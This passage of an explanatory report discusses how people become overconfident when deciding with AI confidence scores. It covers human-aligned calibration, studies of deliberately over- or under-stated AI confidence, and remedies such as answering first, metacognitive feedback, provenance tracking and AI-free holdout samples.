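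The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An older rule, Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, already restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. This gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer whether or not the reviewer makes the decisions more accurate.

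Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But two people who compare the same blurred image with the same passport photograph may well agree on the wrong person, much as models with shared errors agree on wrong answers.

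## What reduces the overconfidence, and why mending one part may not

Calibrating the model, the obvious fix, removes the overconfidence that users would otherwise inherit, but it does not stop them from counting shared evidence twice, as in the two-source example. A calibrated model can even leave a careful user with no sensible rule for acting on its confidence.

### When a calibrated model is not enough

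Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, analyse yes-or-no decisions such as whether to treat a patient. A doctor examines the patient, forms a confidence $h$ that treatment would help, then sees the model's confidence $b$ and decides. She may know things that the model doesn't, which is the main reason for involving her.

They assume that a rational doctor follows a monotone rule, meaning that if she would treat a patient at certain levels of $h$ and $b$, she would also treat when either is higher and neither is lower. Their main result is that in some cases every monotone rule is worse than the best possible rule, even when the model is perfectly calibrated and patients do better, on average, the more confident the doctor is.

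In an invented example, 400 patients are divided equally among the four cells of the table. Each cell shows how many of its 100 patients would benefit from treatment.

| | Model gives 40% | Model gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor gives 45%** | 10 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| **Doctor gives 55%** | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The doctor and the model are both calibrated. For example, the model gives 200 patients a 60% chance of benefiting, and 120 of them would benefit. But the bottom-right cell includes many patients with an old scar that looks like the disease and misleads both the doctor and the model.

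The best rule is to treat when either the doctor or the model favours treatment, but not both. It gives the right decision for 300 patients, but few doctors would think of withholding treatment because the model also favoured it. The best monotone rule, which is to treat everyone except the patients in the top-left cell, is right for 280. Overconfidence is worst where the doctor and the model agree. A doctor who multiplied the odds would be 65% sure that patients in the bottom-right cell would benefit, when only 40% would.

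The condition that rules this out is called human alignment. (It concerns only confidence, and has nothing to do with a model's values.) It requires that

$$P(\text{benefit}\mid h,b)\le P(\text{benefit}\mid h',b')\quad\text{whenever }h\le h'\text{ and }b\le b'.$$

The example violates the condition in the bottom row, where the share who benefit falls from 70% to 40% as the model's confidence rises. Some monotone rule is optimal if the condition holds, and some monotone rule comes within a fixed multiple of $\alpha$ of the best result if the condition fails by no more than a small amount $\alpha$.

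Developers can achieve alignment by multicalibration, which here means calibrating the model separately at each level of the doctor's confidence. The corrected model would show 10% or 80% when she gives 45%, and 70% or 40% when she gives 55%. She could then treat every patient for whom the model shows more than 50%, and be right for 300 patients. But the system needs her confidence before it displays its own, and developers need outcomes for enough patients at every level of her confidence.

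Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked the theory against 15,063 existing predictions by 471 Americans, who had judged the period of paintings, the city in a photograph, people's incomes, and whether a comment was sarcastic. Alignment was nearly perfect in the city task and worst in the income task. The city task was also the only one in which people's final judgements separated the two possible answers better than the model's did. This pattern fits the theory, but the tasks differ in many other ways.

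### Changing the alignment in a card game

A follow-up experiment varied the alignment within a single task. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had people guess the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 red and black cards. They saw 21 of the cards, made a guess and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's confidence and could revise their guess and their own confidence. The AI was calibrated by design, because each figure it gave was the average share of red cards in the piles that received that figure.

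The researchers controlled alignment by biasing which 21 cards players saw. In the poorly aligned group, the maximum violation of the alignment condition was 20 percentage points, compared with 6 and 10 points in two better-aligned groups. Among players whose first guess was wrong, those in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 points more often.

That comparison overstates the benefit of alignment because the groups also saw different evidence, and the biased cards often misled players in the poorly aligned group. A fourth group provides a cleaner test, since it saw cards biased in the same way but had a multicalibrated AI. Multicalibration cut the maximum violation from 20 points to 12, and players made the best guess about 2 points more often. The evidence for this improvement was strong for players who had started with the best guess and weak for those who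 had not. Fitting the correction took data from another 302 people, which is a lot of work for a 2-point gain, although more data or finer levels might achieve more.

Alignment could also help people learn how to use a model. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures a learner's regret, her total loss over $T$ decisions from not knowing the best rule at the start. Suppose she uses $|H|$ levels of confidence and the model uses $|B|$. Without alignment, regret in the hardest cases grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{|H|\,|B|\,T}$. With perfect alignment, a simple learning method keeps regret to the order of $\sqrt{|H|\,T\log T}$, however many levels the model uses.

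Alignment leaves the user less to learn. If a user has four levels of confidence and the model has ten, an unaligned user has to learn the right decision for each of 40 combinations. An aligned user has to learn only four thresholds, one for each level of her own confidence. She should act when the model's confidence is above the threshold for her level.

The researchers tested this by running learning algorithms on recorded data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that looked for thresholds had lower regret than one that learned each combination separately, except when predicting incomes, where alignment was worst. The researchers did not observe people learning. They assumed the learner always finds out the right answer, so their analysis does not cover a lender who never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid.

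### Advice that overstates its confidence

If people misuse accurate confidence figures, developers could show them inaccurate ones. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people respond to advice, then adjusted the confidence the AI displayed to improve people's final answers. The best adjustment made the AI look more confident than its accuracy justified.

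*"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that people tended to ignore advice given with 60% or 70% confidence, although the AI was usually better at the tasks than they were. Exaggerating the AI's confidence, for example from 70% to 80%, raised people's accuracy by about 2% to 6% across four tasks and their confidence by about 5% to 15%.

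Suppose a user is right 60% of the time, is 60% sure of her answers, and ignores AI advice displayed with less than 75% confidence. An AI that is right 70% of the time and accurately displays 70% confidence never influences her. If it displays 80% instead, she follows its advice and becomes 80% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time. Her accuracy has risen by ten points, but she is now overconfident by ten points. This change is helpful if she only needs an answer, but less helpful if her confidence determines how much money she commits or whether she orders another test.

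Vodrahalli and colleagues count a more confident final prediction as part of the improvement, so their measure of success does not penalize this kind of overconfidence. Judging by the published gains, confidence seems to have risen more than accuracy, though the two may not be measured on the same scale.

Li, Yang and Lee's experiment with city photographs, discussed earlier, gives reason to doubt that exaggeration generally helps. The overconfident AI improved accuracy less than the calibrated one did, and people warned about its overconfidence rejected many of its correct answers. Exaggeration probably helps only when people would otherwise underuse good advice, and only until they notice it.

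### Advice that understates its confidence

An AI that shows too little confidence can help people judge better when they later work alone. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They made 100 judgements with feedback, practised with an AI's predictions, and then judged 120 new images without the AI or feedback. The AI was 94% accurate in every group. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its answers.

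Only the cautious display improved people's calibration in the final test, cutting their average calibration error by 4.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by about 3 or 4 points in all three groups. Among people who had seen the cautious probabilities, the share of extreme estimates (at most 10% or at least 90%) also fell, from nearly half at the start to less than 40% by the end.

A calibrated model that is right 94% of the time has to be nearly certain in most cases, which makes it a poor example for novices who are right about 70% of the time. People shown the underconfident display seem to have learned general caution, since their ability to tell the two kinds of cell apart did not clearly improve more than the other groups' did. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that people's self-confidence moves towards the AI's.

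An AI that overstates its confidence can improve the decisions people make with it, while one that understates its confidence can make people less overconfident when they decide without it. A hospital whose doctors work both with and without the AI therefore cannot get both benefits from one confidence display.

### Cutting other links

Other remedies leave the displayed confidence alone or add information to it.

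| Remedy | Link it acts on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the user's answer first | From the model's answer to her first opinion | Time, because she has to work on every case before she gets help |
| Show where the model is strong or weak | From the model's answer to her trust in it | Trust in wrong answers that the display makes look reliable |
| Give feedback on how she uses the model | From her past reliance to her next request | Time to read it, and less use of the model |
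| Track whether reports share a source | From one report to the next | Recording where every report came from |
| Keep some cases free of AI | From the model's output to the records used to judge it | No help from the model on those cases |

Only the trial of metacognitive feedback compared people's confidence with how often they were right, and only on a test they took without AI. We can therefore only infer from accuracy and reliance whether these remedies reduce overconfidence in decisions made with AI.

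**Asking for the user's answer first** is a cognitive forcing design, one that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Others delay the advice or show it only on request. In Agudo and colleagues' experiment with witness statements, answering first greatly improved people's first judgements when the AI was wrong, but it made no clear difference once they had seen the AI's assessment and could revise. Every player in the card game also answered first, and the poorly aligned AI still did less to correct their mistakes.

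The lasting benefit of having users answer first is a record of their answers before and after the AI's advice. Once an organisation learns the outcome, it can count how often the advice corrected a wrong answer and how often it led someone to abandon a right one. Multicalibration also depends on recording the user's confidence before the advice. However, people who have committed to an answer may resist good advice. Testing for that requires cases where the AI is right as well as ones where it is wrong.

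**Showing where the model is strong or weak.** In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge whether others earned more than \$80,000 a year. Most had help from a model that was right in 32 of the 40 cases. For one group, the researchers trained a second model on the first one's mistakes and used it to show how accurate the first had been for similar people.

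| What people saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction and the model's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. Someone who copied every prediction would have scored 80%, so information about individual cases added at most one right answer in 40.

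The researchers chose the model's eight errors so that the extra information was helpful in four and misleading in the other four. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw either kind of extra information followed the model's wrong predictions less often when the display cast doubt on them, but more often when it was reassuring. Behzad and colleagues suggest that showing the model's accuracy for similar people led to slightly better trust than showing the model's own confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant. A model that predicts another model's mistakes is not especially reliable either, and theirs was right only 66% of the time about whether a prediction was correct.

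**Metacognitive feedback.** Users can also get feedback on their own behaviour. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised fraction problems and then took a test without AI. During practice, most could use an assistant that gave hints by default and full answers on request. After each practice problem, some received a short message describing how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their understanding.

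| | Practice problems where people requested the full answer | Right answers in the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 65% |
| AI | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |

Across the whole experiment, which also tested a points reward for using less help, feedback roughly halved the odds of requesting an answer and raised the odds of a right answer in the test by about half. Both results were statistically significant in the one-sided tests the researchers had planned, but the uncertainty is large, and the effect on test scores could be close to zero. The points reward made people use the assistant less overall but had no clear effect on requests for full answers or on test scores.

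The feedback changed what people did, but it did not detectably improve how accurately they predicted their scores or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, people in the study by Fernandes and colleagues still overestimated their scores when offered a bonus for accurate estimates. Maier and colleagues had checked beforehand that the assistant's answers were correct, so their trial does not show whether feedback helps people notice bad advice.

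### Tracking where a report came from

Recording which reports repeat earlier ones is a direct way to stop people and models from counting evidence twice. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to use such records. The models read reports about yes-or-no questions, such as whether a package was authentic. Each report either contained a new observation or repeated an earlier one and linked to the report it came from.

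Ordinary training taught the models the correct probability for individual sets of reports. The new method added two main requirements. Repeating old evidence had to leave a model's answer unchanged, and new evidence had to change the answer by the same amount no matter how often the old evidence had been repeated.

The researchers then added eight reports that repeated old evidence and quoted the model's own previous answers. After ordinary training, these reports shifted the two models' log-odds by an average of 1.0 and 1.1. After the new training, the shifts were about 0.1, reductions of 91% and 89%. A shift of 1 would raise a probability of 70% to 86%, while a shift of 0.1 would raise it to 72%. Errors in the models' response to new evidence also fell, by 41% to 44%, so the models had not simply learned to ignore new reports.

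Huang and colleagues also simulated a feedback loop in which people repeated the model's reports more often when it was more confident. The new training reduced the resulting errors by 65% to 91%. However, the experiment involved no real people and measured the models' probabilities rather than anyone's decisions.

The method also needs complete and correct links, which are often missing. In the *Lacey* case, Copeland's colleagues could not tell from his outline that some of his research came from AI tools. A user who retells a chatbot's suggestion in her own words leaves no link either. And if two models make the same mistake because they had similar training, the records will show two separate sources.

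### Keeping some cases free of AI

An organisation can measure a model's actual accuracy by setting aside a random sample of cases in which nobody sees the model's output until someone has recorded the right answer. In the earlier example, counting users' agreement as accuracy made a model that was right 70% of the time appear 89% accurate. A sample of 100 cases would measure its accuracy to within about 9 points, which is enough to expose the error. Getting to within 5 points would take about 320 cases. If the model normally prevents five mistakes in every hundred cases, withholding its output in 100 cases would lead to about five extra mistakes.

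When an organisation's decisions determine which outcomes it sees, it also has to make some of those decisions differently. The lender in the earlier example refused 400 applicants, 60% of whom would have repaid. If it approved a random 40 of them, it could expect 24 to repay and 16 to default. It would lose money on the defaults, but the results would show that the model was wrong about most of the people it rejected. A hospital can't withhold a treatment it believes in just to test a model, but it can randomly choose which caregivers see the predictions, as van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest.

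Hiding the model does not remove what people have already learned from it. Glickman and Sharot's participants became more biased even in answers they gave before seeing the network's. Some of the people who provide the right answers should therefore never have used the model. Keeping cases aside also does not reduce users' overconfidence unless they learn the results. In the income experiment by Li and colleagues, people's confidence drifted less towards the AI's when they learned after every question whether they had been right.

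### Repairing one link at a time

A fix can work as intended and still leave most of the overconfidence. Suppose a radiologist is right 70% of the time when she is 70% confident. A model that reads the same film gives 80% confidence in cases where it is right 70% of the time. As in the two-source example with shared evidence, the right confidence when they agree is 70%. The table shows her final confidence.

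| | Model gives 80% | Developers calibrate the model to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| **She treats the readings as separate evidence** | 90% | 84.5% |
| **She knows the evidence is shared and adopts the model's figure** | 80% | 70% |

She starts out overconfident by 20 points. Calibrating the model, for instance with the training rewards described earlier, removes only about 6 of them on its own. Telling her that the evidence is shared removes about 10 on its own, and doing both removes all 20.

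A repair can also stop working because another part of the system changes. In the example with 400 patients, multicalibration raised right decisions to 300 by using the doctor's own confidence. Suppose that after months of working with the model, her confidence is 55% for every patient, an extreme version of the drift that Li and colleagues found. The system would then apply the correction for her high-confidence cases to everyone. It would show 70% where the original model gave 40%, and 40% where the original gave 60%.

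If she still treated everyone with a figure above 50%, she would now be right for only 160 of the 400 patients. With the original calibrated model and the same cutoff, she would have been right for 240. The correction has become harmful even though the model hasn't changed. Developers would have to keep refitting the model to new outcomes. But the proof that alignment speeds up learning assumes that the model and its alignment with the user stay fixed.
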